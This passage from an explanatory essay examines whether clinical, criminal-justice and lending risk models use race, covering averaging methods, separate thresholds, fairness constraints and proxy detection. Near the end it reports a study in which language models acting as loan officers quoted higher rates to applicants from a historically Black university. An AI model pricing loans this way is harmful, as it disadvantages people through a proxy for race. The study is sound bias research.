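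These changes barely showed up in standard measures of overall accuracy. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model will give a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. Removing race lowered the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.677, so a developer who looked at nothing else would conclude that the model did not need race. Black women had only 9 percent of the yearly mammograms, so errors about them hardly affected the overall figure. The ranking within each racial group also barely changed, because a variable that is the same for everyone in a group can do little to sort them.

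The model's risk estimate depended on more than race. Kerlikowske and colleagues describe a 59-year-old postmenopausal Black woman with obesity and dense breasts, whom the model puts at high risk. It would put her at average risk if she were of normal weight and had less dense breasts.

The study is good evidence that the race-blind version underestimates Black women's risk, but weaker evidence that the women would be healthier with the race-aware version. That version flags 58.5 percent of Black women screened yearly, and the great majority will not get an advanced cancer in the next six years. More frequent mammograms and additional scans bring false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, which the researchers did not weigh against the cancers found. They also set the cutoffs between risk categories at percentiles, flagging roughly the riskiest quarter of women, so nobody has shown that the cutoff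 is the risk level above which more screening does more good than harm.

### Colorectal cancer and a weaker result

Results were more mixed in a smaller study of patients who had already had surgery for colorectal cancer. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, to predict whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could decide how closely to monitor each patient. The cancer returned in 13.8 percent of Black patients, 13.0 percent of Hispanic patients, 12.5 percent of Asian patients and 9.5 percent of white patients.

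The study compared four models. One left race out, one included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage, one let race alter the effect of every other input, and one used a separate formula for each group. The model without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51, compared with 1.09 for the simplest model that included race.

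At a threshold of 5 percent, the simplest race-aware model missed fewer recurrences in every group except white patients.

| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | Healthy patients flagged, without race | Healthy patients flagged, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
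| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Here "healthy" means that the cancer did not return. Multiplying these rates by each group's size and recurrence rate gives a rough count of patients. With race as an input, the model missed recurrences in about ten more white patients and about ten fewer patients in the other groups. The difference for Black patients was one person. The overall share of missed recurrences hardly changed (7.2 percent without race, 7.3 percent with it).

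The researchers also calculated net benefit, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary monitoring from the benefit of catching recurrences. At the 5 percent threshold, including race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for Black and white patients and for the whole group. This does not contradict Manski's inequality, which applies to exact probabilities, because the model had to estimate the effect of race from about 60 recurrences among Asian patients and 76 among Black patients. The two models that used race in more ways had a lower overall net benefit than either of the simpler ones. Adding an input can make decisions worse when there are too few records to estimate its effect well.

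The researchers still conclude that including race made the model fairer, mainly because calibration became more even and the model missed fewer recurrences in minority groups. They describe including race as a practical short-term measure that does not address the causes of the disparity. Their data support the claim about calibration better than any claim that Black patients would receive better care.

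The raw gap in event rates between Black and white patients can make a modest race effect look larger than it is. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that, unlike the PREVENT equations, includes Black race as an input. The researchers kept race partly because PREVENT's alternative, a deprivation score for the patient's zip code, describes an area and not a person. Among the study's 6,940 patients, 35.9 percent of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7 percent of white patients. The researchers say that removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points.

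The 3-point underestimate for Black patients assumes that someone deletes the race term from the finished formula. If the developers instead fitted a new model without race, its baseline would rise to match the average patient. Because 59 percent of the patients were Black, the underestimate would then be closer to 1 point. Age, smoking, blood pressure and the other inputs account for most of the 15-point gap. The data were also compatible with race having no effect (odds ratio 1.11, 95 percent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.27). The researchers dropped sex from their shorter formula because its effect was weak, but kept race, whose effect was only slightly stronger.

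### Why a better score may change little

A more accurate risk score does not necessarily leave patients better off. In the most important reply to Manski, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) accept that race improves predictions but ask how much the improvement benefits patients.

One study used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. Without race, the predictions were too low for Asian Americans and too high for white Americans. About 2 percent of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1 percent had diabetes, while just under 1.5 percent of white Americans with a predicted risk of 2 percent had it. Adding race fixed the problem, but adding ten or so other inputs, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, did not.

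At a screening threshold of 1.5 percent, most people got the same recommendation whether or not the model used race: 84 percent of Asian Americans, 93 percent of white Americans, 96 percent of Hispanic Americans and 97 percent of Black Americans. If a screening test costs $100, including the time a person takes off work, the race-aware model was worth an average of about $1.50 per person. Asian Americans gained the most, at nearly $8, and white Americans gained $1.60 by avoiding unnecessary tests. Black and Hispanic Americans gained almost nothing.

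The gain is small partly because a changed score matters only if it crosses the threshold. Someone whose risk goes from 8 percent to 10 percent gets tested either way. The other reason is that people whose decisions do change have little at stake. The researchers set the value of finding a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a test, so testing a person with risk p is worth 70p − 1 tests:

- At a risk of 1.4 percent, testing loses about $2.
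- At 1.6 percent, it gains $12.
- At 2 percent, it gains $40.
- At 10 percent, it gains $600.

Testing someone whose risk is around 1.5 percent has a net benefit close to zero, because doctors should set the threshold where the benefits and downsides of testing are equal. A race-blind model makes most of its mistakes about people near that threshold. Missing somebody whose risk is 10 percent would be very harmful, but a model would have to greatly underestimate their risk to do so.

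The *Annals of Internal Medicine* version of *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) examined three other diseases instead of diabetes and reached a similar result. In the table, one unit of net benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease, before subtracting costs.

| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people, race-blind | Gain from adding race |
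|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Including race increased the benefit of the heart disease model by about half a percent, the lung cancer model by 1 percent and the breast cancer model by 4 percent. Gains were largest for the groups whose race-blind scores were furthest off: Black patients for heart disease, Asian patients for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people. But even an average gain of 2 units per 10,000 would total 2,000 units across ten million adults.

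These calculations may overstate or understate the benefit of using race. The researchers treated the existing race-aware models as correct, and made the race-blind scores by averaging the race-aware ones over the racial groups. If the labels behind those models are biased, using race may help less than the table shows, or may do harm. The researchers also assumed that treatment benefits everyone equally, and using race would help more if some groups benefit more from treatment. Breast cancer may be such a case. Coots and colleagues note that Black women are less likely than white women to get breast cancer, but 40 percent more likely to die of it. Their model predicts any invasive cancer, whereas Kerlikowske and colleagues' model predicts advanced cancer, which Black women get at twice the rate of white women.

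That difference helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In Kerlikowske and colleagues' data, removing race cut the share of Black women flagged by 34 percentage points, far more than the few percent whose decisions changed for Coots and colleagues. The median predicted risk for Black women without advanced cancer was 0.44 percent with race and 0.27 percent without it. The cut-off for intermediate risk was about 0.38 percent, between the two medians, so removing race moved many of these women below it. The finding that most people get the same decision therefore depends on the disease and the threshold, and does not hold for every model. It is also harder to tell in the breast cancer case whether each changed decision does little harm, because the cut-offs don't mark the point where harms and benefits balance.

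The urinary infection calculator provides an independent test, in which replacing race changed many decisions but did not detectably change average outcomes. Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree for feverish children that covered catheterization, urine testing, antibiotics and possible complications, and valued each outcome using realistic costs. Moving from the 2018 version to the version without race changed the catheter recommendation for about 30 percent of Black children, mostly from no to yes, and 24 percent of other children, mostly from yes to no. The calculator's sensitivity became more equal between the two groups. Average expected utility was 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, a difference well within chance. The newer version also added two inputs, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing race rather than simply deleting it.

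Coots and colleagues say that a gain this small may not justify using race where there are strong reasons to avoid it, such as a loss of trust in medicine. Their argument is consistent with Manski's algebra. He demands that critics show why the benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm, and they show that the harm is slight in some common uses. But nobody has measured how much trust a race-blind diabetes score would win, so it is unclear whether the benefit exceeds even a slight harm.

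### When there is not enough care to go round

The gains are small when the threshold is set where benefits equal costs. But when a health system has fewer places than patients who would benefit, capacity determines the threshold, which can be much higher.

Coots and colleagues imagine that the United States could afford to screen only the riskiest half of adults for diabetes. The risk threshold for screening would rise to about 6 percent, but screening would still be worthwhile for anyone above 1.5 percent. A person at 6 percent would gain 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2 times the cost of a test, or $320, so it would matter a great deal if a race-blind score put them just below the threshold. They estimate that the benefit of using race would then be about ten times greater for racial minorities. In the heart disease example, if only the riskiest quarter of patients could have statins, adding race would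 provide about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black patients, on top of the 533 from the race-blind model.

Scarcity also violates one of Manski's assumptions, that one patient's care does not affect another's. When the number of places is fixed, a more accurate score that moves a Black patient above the cutoff moves someone else below it. Average results still improve, because the places go to people with more to gain, but the guarantee that no racial group does worse no longer holds. In Coots and colleagues' examples, Black patients gain places for heart disease and lung cancer care, and lower-risk white, Asian and Hispanic patients lose them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many states allocated scarce treatments using algorithms that took race into account, on the principle of equal treatment for equal risk.

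Including race reduces disparities in those examples because the groups with worse health also had higher risk scores. By Zink and colleagues' argument about unreliable inputs, it would have a similar effect wherever missing information makes a disadvantaged group look healthier than it is. In the kidney equation, including race has the opposite effect. Even a smaller race multiplier, chosen to match measured kidney function, would make Black patients wait longer to start building up transplant waiting time than no multiplier would.

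## The case for using race to build the model but not to score people

Developers can use race when they fit a formula to past records and when they apply the formula to a new person. Deleting race removes it from both steps. Supporters of a middle position would include race in the fitting but ignore it in the scoring. They argue that fitting a formula without race shifts part of the effect of race onto the other inputs.

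In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), Pope and Sydnor proposed a way to use race to build a model but not to score people. They tried it on the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to identify unemployed people who are likely to run out of benefits. Yang and Dobbie applied the method to criminal justice in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020). They reviewed eight widely used tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and none had a race variable.

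### The averaging method

In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, and the only input, x, is either 0 or 1. Everyone's outcome is 10 + 4x, plus 6 for members of group B. The input equals 1 for a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B.

A race-aware model fitted to these records recovers the formula exactly. Its average score is 11 for group A (10 + 4 × 0.25) and 19 for group B (10 + 4 × 0.75 + 6), a gap of 8.

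A race-blind model uses only x. Three quarters of the people with x = 1 belong to group B, so their average outcome is 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 18.5. Only a quarter of the people with x = 0 belong to group B, so their average is 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 11.5. The model therefore gives x a weight of 7 instead of 4. The extra 3, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, is the group effect (6) multiplied by the difference in group B's share between the two sets of people (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5).

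The averaging method first fits the model with race included. The regression compares people of the same race who differ in x, which gives x its weight of 4. The developer then scores everyone as if their race were the population average, here half A and half B. Everyone gets half of the 6 points, so people with x = 0 score 13 and people with x = 1 score 17, whatever their race.

| Model | Score if x = 0 | Score if x = 1 | Average, group A | Average, group B | Gap | Average error |
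|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-aware | 10 (A), 16 (B) | 14 (A), 20 (B) | 11 | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Race-blind | 11.5 | 18.5 | 13.25 | 16.75 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Averaging | 13 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is the average distance between a person's score and their outcome. Averaging narrows the gap but makes the predictions worse. It also changes scores within each group. Members of group A with x = 1 have an outcome of 14, but the race-blind model scores them at 18.5 because most people with x = 1 belong to the other group. Averaging lowers their score to 17.

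Yang and Dobbie call the 6 points a direct effect of race and the extra weight on x a proxy effect. They consider a tool race-neutral only if it has neither. The remaining gap of 2 comes from x itself, and they don't regard it as unfair. Pope and Sydnor had sorted inputs into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious ones. Yang and Dobbie drop this sorting because people disagree about which group an input belongs in, and they treat every input correlated with race the same way.

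### What the six points stand for

Whether averaging improves on simply deleting race depends on why group B's outcomes are 6 points higher.

Suppose the outcome is real need for medical care. Group B's average need is 19 and its average score is 16, so averaging underestimates its need by 3 points. The race-blind model underestimates it by only 2.25, because the inflated weight on x makes up some of the difference. A clinic that gives more care to people with higher scores would give group B less care if it used averaging than if it deleted race. The same would probably happen with the breast cancer model, whose race-blind version already predicted only 61 advanced cancers in Black women for every 100 that occurred. Averaging would remove whatever correction the other inputs were providing.

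Now suppose the 6 points are an error in the records. For example, the outcome is arrests, and the police arrest members of group B more often for the same conduct, so everyone's true figure is 10 + 4x. The scores from averaging are 3 points too high for everyone, but they rank people correctly and treat the two groups alike. That works only because the error is the same for every member of group B. If the police also stop more people in group B and give more of them a criminal record, and x is having a record, averaging does not correct that error. Yang and Dobbie concede that their method does not correct inputs or labels that misstate what people did, so replacing a biased label is a separate remedy.

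The racial difference can also be real but undeserved. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending but left it out of its risk tool, reasoning that race was standing in for things the commission could not measure, such as poverty, bad schools and a lack of jobs. Yang and Dobbie's method extends that reasoning to the weights on the other inputs.

A 3-point underestimate hurts group B in the clinic but helps them in court, where a lower score means a better chance of release. The method therefore suits decisions that burden people with high scores much better than decisions that help them.

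### Pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on New York City court records from November 2008 to November 2013. They studied 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, and predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York judges could legally consider when setting bail. Ten percent of the white defendants and 16 percent of the Black defendants missed a court date. The inputs were age, current charge, earlier convictions, earlier failures to appear and the average income of the county of arrest, chosen to resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a race-blind bail tool.

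In the model that included race, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same other inputs. Leaving race out changed the other weights only slightly. A drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points with race included and by 7.2 points without it. Because 12 percent of white defendants faced that charge, compared with 4 percent of Black defendants, it partly served as a proxy for being white in the race-blind model. The weight on earlier failures to appear, 2.4 points each, was almost the same in both models.

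To compare the models, the researchers ranked all the defendants by score, simulated releasing the half with the lowest predicted risk, and recorded who was released and how many had missed court.

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race-aware | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race-blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averaging | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

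Deleting race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging added another 0.9. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city, averaging would have led to about 3,500 more releases of Black defendants over the period than the race-blind model, and to 76 more missed court dates. In the cases they studied, the 0.9 points amount to about 1,200 releases. The gain from averaging shrinks as judges release more people, to 0.4 points when they release 70 percent and almost nothing when they release 90 percent.

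Black men made up 76 percent of the defendants but a smaller share of those released, even under the averaging model. They had more prior convictions than white men and more prior failures to appear, averaging 1.9 compared with 0.9. Yang and Dobbie accept the remaining gap because it comes from the records, but someone who thinks biased policing produced part of those records won't.

The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because there was little accuracy to lose. The inputs explained less than 5 percent of the variation in who missed court, with or without race. The data also cover only people whom judges released, and the weights might be different for those they detained.

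The last row of the table shows Yang and Dobbie's second proposal, which is to fit the model on white defendants alone and use the resulting formula for everyone. They reason that criminal records and arrests may be more accurate for white people, so the weights would be less affected by biased policing. Some weights changed a lot. Being ten years older lowered the risk of missing court by 2.6 points in the full data but by 1.2 points among white men. A property charge lowered the risk in the full data but raised it among white men.

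This version did not reliably help Black defendants. At a release rate of 70 percent, slightly fewer of the defendants released were Black than under the race-blind model. It helped much more when the researchers predicted rearrest instead of missed court dates, with an estimated 7,600 more Black defendants released than under the race-blind model, compared with 3,300 more under averaging. Neil Powe objected that one way of removing race from the kidney equation throws away what Black research subjects contributed, and the same objection would apply to this version in medicine.

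In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool in use built in either way. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission came close. It developed a risk scale that left out race and county, and reported that its analysis had controlled for both so that the other inputs would not absorb their effects.

### When averaging is hard to do

The averaging method depends on the model having a stable weight on race. The legal scholar Talia Gillis tested it with a lasso, a regression that drops inputs that add little. Whether the lasso kept race depended on the sample of records, and when it did keep race, the weight varied. If the lasso drops race, the other inputs absorb its effect again, and in the worked example the weight on x would move from 4 back towards 7. The developer would believe that the method had removed the proxy effect when it hadn't.

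Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can adjust each input for race before giving it to the software. In the worked example, they would subtract the group's average from x, so that x = 1 becomes 0.75 for a member of group A and 0.25 for a member of group B. The software can no longer drop race, since race is not among its inputs. But developers need to know a new person's race to adjust that person's inputs. Two people with x = 1 would then score 18 in group A and 16 in group B, so the repaired method scores people by race, which the original was designed to avoid. Developers could instead fit the model on adjusted inputs and score people on their raw ones. That recovers the weight of 4 in a simple regression, but it is not guaranteed to work in a complicated model. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* also sets out to remove the influence of sensitive characteristics from models of any kind.

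The method also needs data on race, which the law often prevents modellers from collecting or using. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, which Yang and Dobbie say makes it impossible to remove proxy effects from credit scores. According to IZA World of Labor (2021), states that follow privacy laws such as the EU's have made it unlawful to use ethnicity in models that predict long-term unemployment, though it describes a report that suggests allowing such variables at only one stage of the modelling.

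### Separate thresholds for each group

Averaging does not aim at any particular racial balance. A decision-maker who wants one can set a different threshold for each group. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues recommend making the most accurate predictions possible, with race included, and then choosing thresholds that produce the mix society wants.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if the scores are exact probabilities, setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given balance between groups. Suppose a rule selects too few people from group B. To close the gap, it must accept more people from B, reject more people from A, or both. Accuracy falls least if it accepts the highest-scoring rejected people in B and rejects the lowest-scoring accepted people in A, which amounts to lowering B's threshold and raising A's. No rule that ignores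 race can be more accurate at the same selection rates.

Separate thresholds also ensure that nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring member of their own group. They let the decision-maker require that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose a place they would otherwise have had.

Even the most accurate way to balance selection between groups can find far fewer cases. In the screening example at the start, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B had a 10 percent risk of disease, and everyone else had a 1 percent risk. If the health system gives 700 places to the people at highest risk, it finds 70 cases. If it gives 350 places to each group, it turns away 150 people in group A with a 10 percent risk and invites 150 people in group B with a 1 percent risk. It then finds about 56 cases, and all of the lost cases are in group A.

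Thresholds of this kind differ from the lower body mass index at which doctors screen Asian Americans for diabetes. Body mass index understates Asian Americans' risk, so the lower cut-off treats people at equal risk more equally, whereas lowering one group's threshold on a calibrated risk score treats them less equally.

Separate thresholds for each race require knowing a person's race at the moment of decision, even if the score itself is race-blind. They therefore fall outside the middle position, which uses race only to build the model. Yang and Dobbie favour separate thresholds on statistical grounds but doubt that American courts would allow them.

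### Fairness constraints in training

The disparate learning processes described at the start also let developers pursue balance without using race to score people. Some penalise unequal results during training, and others change the training records beforehand, for instance by giving some more weight.

Lipton and colleagues use 2,000 simulated job applicants to show how this approach can go wrong. In their data, employers had hired people purely for their work experience, and women averaged 5 years of it compared with 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had nothing to do with the job. An ordinary model hired on experience and chose far more men. A model trained under a fairness constraint came close to hiring equal shares of men and women, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired and instead chose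 long-haired men with less experience.

Because the model doesn't use sex when it scores people, it can close the gap only by giving higher scores for traits that women have more often than men. Developers therefore have an incentive to add such traits, since an input that reveals race or sex makes the constraint easier to meet even if it is irrelevant to the job.

Averaging avoids this problem. Among applicants of the same sex and experience, hair length does not predict who got hired, so a model fitted with sex included would give it a weight of about zero, and averaging would keep it there. Lipton and colleagues' criticism applies to methods that force groups' results to be similar, whereas Pope and Sydnor's method only removes the part of a variable's weight that comes from its link to group membership.

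Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, look for the most accurate predictions whose distribution is the same in both groups. When the model doesn't receive the protected attribute, the best formula uses the ordinary prediction and a measure of how much more likely the person's inputs are in one group than in the other, which is in effect a guess at the person's group. Developers commonly estimate each person's group and then correct the score as if the estimate were true, but this generally fails to give both groups the same distribution of predictions.

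The worked example shows how much accuracy can fall when the groups' average scores must be equal. The only input is x, which is more common in group B, so a formula without race can equalise the averages only by ignoring x. Everyone then gets a score of 15, and the average error rises to 4. If the formula could use race, a developer could add 4 points to everyone in group A and subtract 4 from everyone in group B. The averages would again be equal, and people with x = 1 would still score higher than others in their own group.

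Generali Lince and colleagues propose milder penalties for this reason. The type of penalty matters as well as its size. One type changes everyone's prediction a little, while the other makes predictions equal for some people and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Whether this is still unequal treatment

Supporters of the middle position say that a formula that never receives a person's race cannot treat that person differently because of it. Lipton and colleagues reply that this difference is only formal. If the other inputs are enough to work out someone's race, a powerful enough model can reproduce any rule that uses race directly, and they see no reason to judge the disguised rule more leniently than the open one. When the inputs reveal race only in part, as they usually do, the benefits and harms also fall on the wrong people, as in the hiring example. They would prefer that decision-makers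 who want balance use race openly.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) lists models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables as a possible remedy. But it observes that fitting such a model "explicitly discriminates" by group in order to shield people from the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reject that description because, under averaging, two people who differ only in race always get the same score, which they think is what equal treatment requires. The race data affect the formula, but the same formula applies to everyone.

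In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim makes a broader defense of race-aware design. Scholars often treat any use of race in building a model as a form of affirmative action that needs special justification, but Kim thinks they should first ask whether it is discrimination at all. Developers make many choices, including which records to use, what to predict and which inputs to include, and several models may perform equally well while giving different answers about the same person. Because there is no single correct model to start from, a white applicant who does worse under a model revised to account for race has not necessarily lost anything they were entitled to.

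In the worked example, a person in group A with x = 0 scores 11.5 in the race-blind model and 13 under averaging. If high scores count against people, averaging leaves that person worse off. Kim's argument implies that 11.5 is not a natural starting point, because it depends on the developer's decision to leave out race and let x absorb part of its effect.

Kim's argument is strongest when the competing models are about equally accurate, as in New York, where the race-blind and averaging models differed by 0.02 points in missed court dates. It is weaker when balance greatly reduces accuracy. In the screening example, the people in group A who lose their places can point to a rule that would have found 14 more cases of disease.

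Kim thinks developers are not classifying anyone by race when they collect more records from an underrepresented group or reconsider what the model should predict. Giving the model a person's race when it scores them raises harder questions, and Kim defends some but not all uses of that kind. American courts might not accept these distinctions.

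## Whether other variables bring race back

After a developer removes race from a model, the model may use the remaining inputs as substitutes, because they still differ between racial groups. This is why the weight on x rose from 4 to 7 in the worked example with groups A and B. Real models have many more inputs. A person's postcode, name, school and purchases each give a little information about their race, and together they can give a lot.

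Suppose that 20 percent of loan applicants belong to a group, and that five traits are each twice as common inside the group as outside it. The odds that an applicant belongs to the group start at 1 to 4 and double with each trait the bank finds. The chance of membership is 33 percent after one trait, 67 percent after three and 89 percent after all five. This assumes that the traits are unrelated to one another both inside and outside the group. In practice, people who live in the same neighbourhood often attend the same schools and use the same shops, so later traits add less than earlier ones. Most people also have only some of the traits, so the bank can guess membership well for some applicants and poorly for others.

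This is the redundant encoding that Dwork and colleagues described, and its strength varies widely. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a protected attribute from the other inputs in several datasets common in fairness research. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For race, the AUC was 0.98 in a dataset on crime, 0.69 in court data linked to COMPAS and 0.68 in survey data on employment. The crime dataset describes whole American communities, while the other two describe individuals, whose race the inputs predicted only roughly.

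### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that a race-blind model "still uses race" may mean that its inputs are enough to predict race, that the model relies on this information, or that the reliance harms a group. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

A model can include inputs that predict race without using them as a substitute for it. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, earlier failures to appear in court helped predict race, but the model's weight on them hardly changed when the researchers left race out.

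A model can also use a substitute for race in a way that helps the disadvantaged group, as the inflated weight on x did in the clinic version of the worked example. A model can also serve one group badly without detecting race, for example because the records it uses are less complete for that group.

### Guessing race from redacted police reports

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative with people's names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race blacked out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested how much information about race remains. They developed bc2, which uses a language model to do the redaction, and California prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. bc2 also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye colour, which the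 law does not require.

The researchers collected police reports through public records requests and selected 1,445 that named a single arrested person and recorded that person's race. For each narrative, a language model scored many kinds of clue, such as names, places, clothing, ways of speaking, jobs and cars, from 0 to 100 for how strongly each kind suggested that the person was not white. A logistic regression then combined the scores to guess the person's race. To imitate each redaction rule, the researchers deleted the scores for the clues it would remove and fitted the regression again.

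They compared people only within the same county, because a prosecutor already knows the county and may know who tends to be arrested there.

| Information available | AUC for guessing race |
|---|---|
| The whole narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the state's required redactions | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

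The required redactions leave a lot of information. Removing locations and more physical details closes about 43 percent of the remaining gap to the last row, but a guesser would still do better than chance. Some clues are hard to remove without damaging the evidence. For instance, Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's quoted words in African American Vernacular English because the prosecutor needs an accurate account.

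These figures assume perfect redaction. In a separate test, 3.3 percent of narratives processed by bc2 still contained information the law requires to be removed. The guesses came from a language model followed by a regression, and an experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse.

The experiment supports only the claim that a reader could predict race. It did not test whether prosecutors do so or whether they charge people differently as a result, and Walia and colleagues describe earlier evidence of racial bias in charging as mixed. They recently finished a randomised trial of how blinding affects charging decisions. They also say blinding could backfire, because if most people arrested in a county belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors may imagine every redacted suspect as a member of it and treat everyone more harshly.

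### Finding a proxy inside a model

To find out whether a model relies on information about race, researchers have to examine the model as well as its inputs. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, give a formal definition for models that multiply each input X by a weight β and add up the results. They call any part of that sum a component:

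P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

A component can include all of one term, none of another and 70 percent of a third. The fractions matter because a mixture can track race more closely than any whole term does. Each component has two measurements, where Z is the protected attribute and Ŷ is the model's prediction:

- association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ (Var(P) × Var(Z)), the squared correlation between the component and race
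- influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(Ŷ), the component's variation relative to the variation in the whole prediction

A model uses a proxy for race if at least one of its components exceeds a chosen threshold for association with race and for influence on the score. Both measurements are needed because a surname might track race closely but have a weight near zero, and blood pressure might largely determine the score but have little to do with race.

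A model has infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues picture each component as an arrow whose length represents its influence. The smaller the angle between this arrow and an arrow for race, the stronger the component's association with race. The worst proxy is the longest arrow inside a cone around the race arrow. Their fast version of the search takes less than a second and never misses a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies because it overestimates influence.

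They tried the method on a list that Chicago police used to rate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the model itself, so they fitted a copy that explained about 80 percent of the variation in the original scores for 290,085 people. The proxies for race were weak. Components with an association of at least 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.22) had an influence below 0.01. Much of the remaining proxy effect came from gang membership, which an analyst might consider a legitimate predictor of shootings.

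The researchers built the second model themselves to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The model's predictions were more closely associated with race (0.65) than the crime rate itself was (0.48). Removing any one input hardly helped, because the others could replace it.

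The definition does not take into account why a component influences the prediction. In the worked example with groups A and B, x has an association of 0.25 with group membership and an influence of 1, because it is the only input. Both figures are the same whether its weight is 7 or 4, so Yeom and colleagues' test gives the race-blind model and the averaging model the same result. Yang and Dobbie would say that only the race-blind model has a proxy effect. To find out whether an input is predictive because of its link to race, an analyst needs to compare people of the same race, as Yang and Dobbie's regression does.

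### Loan offers from language models

Language models have billions of weights, which makes them hard to take apart in this way. Researchers can instead change one detail in the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told five openly available language models from 2024 to act as loan officers and quote an interest rate for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They wrote two versions of each applicant, one who had attended Howard, a historically Black university, and one who had attended Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 percent of students are Black.

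The table shows how much more the models charged the Howard graduate on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last column shows the extra charge for the Black applicant when the researchers stated the applicant's race instead of the university.

| Model | University, credit score only | University, full financial profile | Race stated, full financial profile |
|---|---|---|---|
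| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 27 | 1 | 14 |
| Command R | −13 | 12 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 24 | 12 | 16 |

With the full profile, which included income, debts and the size of the loan, all five models charged the Howard graduate more. Three of the gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that earlier research found between Black and white borrowers with human lenders after similar adjustments. The extra information did not always narrow the gap, which grew from almost zero to 16 basis points for the larger Llama model.

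Because each pair of applicants differed only in the university, its name must have caused the difference in rates. It is less certain that race was the reason, since Brigham Young is a Mormon university and the swap also changed the applicant's likely religion and region. To test this, Cook and Kazinnik compared a network's internal activity on otherwise identical sentences about a Black man and a white man. The university names strongly triggered the pattern that distinguished the two sentences, while the other words hardly did. This supports the view that the network associated the names with race, but religion or region may also have affected the rate.

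This experiment is the clearest evidence here that a model disadvantages people by using a substitute for race, but the setting is artificial. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model set rates on its own, and they present the experiment as a worst case.

Machine-learning models of mortgage default may widen racial gaps because they reconstruct race from other inputs, or because they predict default better and the better predictions happen to favour white borrowers. The economist Andreas Fuster and his colleagues (2022) compared machine-learning and traditional models on American mortgage data to separate these explanations. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and the researchers attributed the change mainly to the new models' flexibility rather than to their reconstructing race. If they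 are right, preventing a model from inferring race would do little to close that gap.

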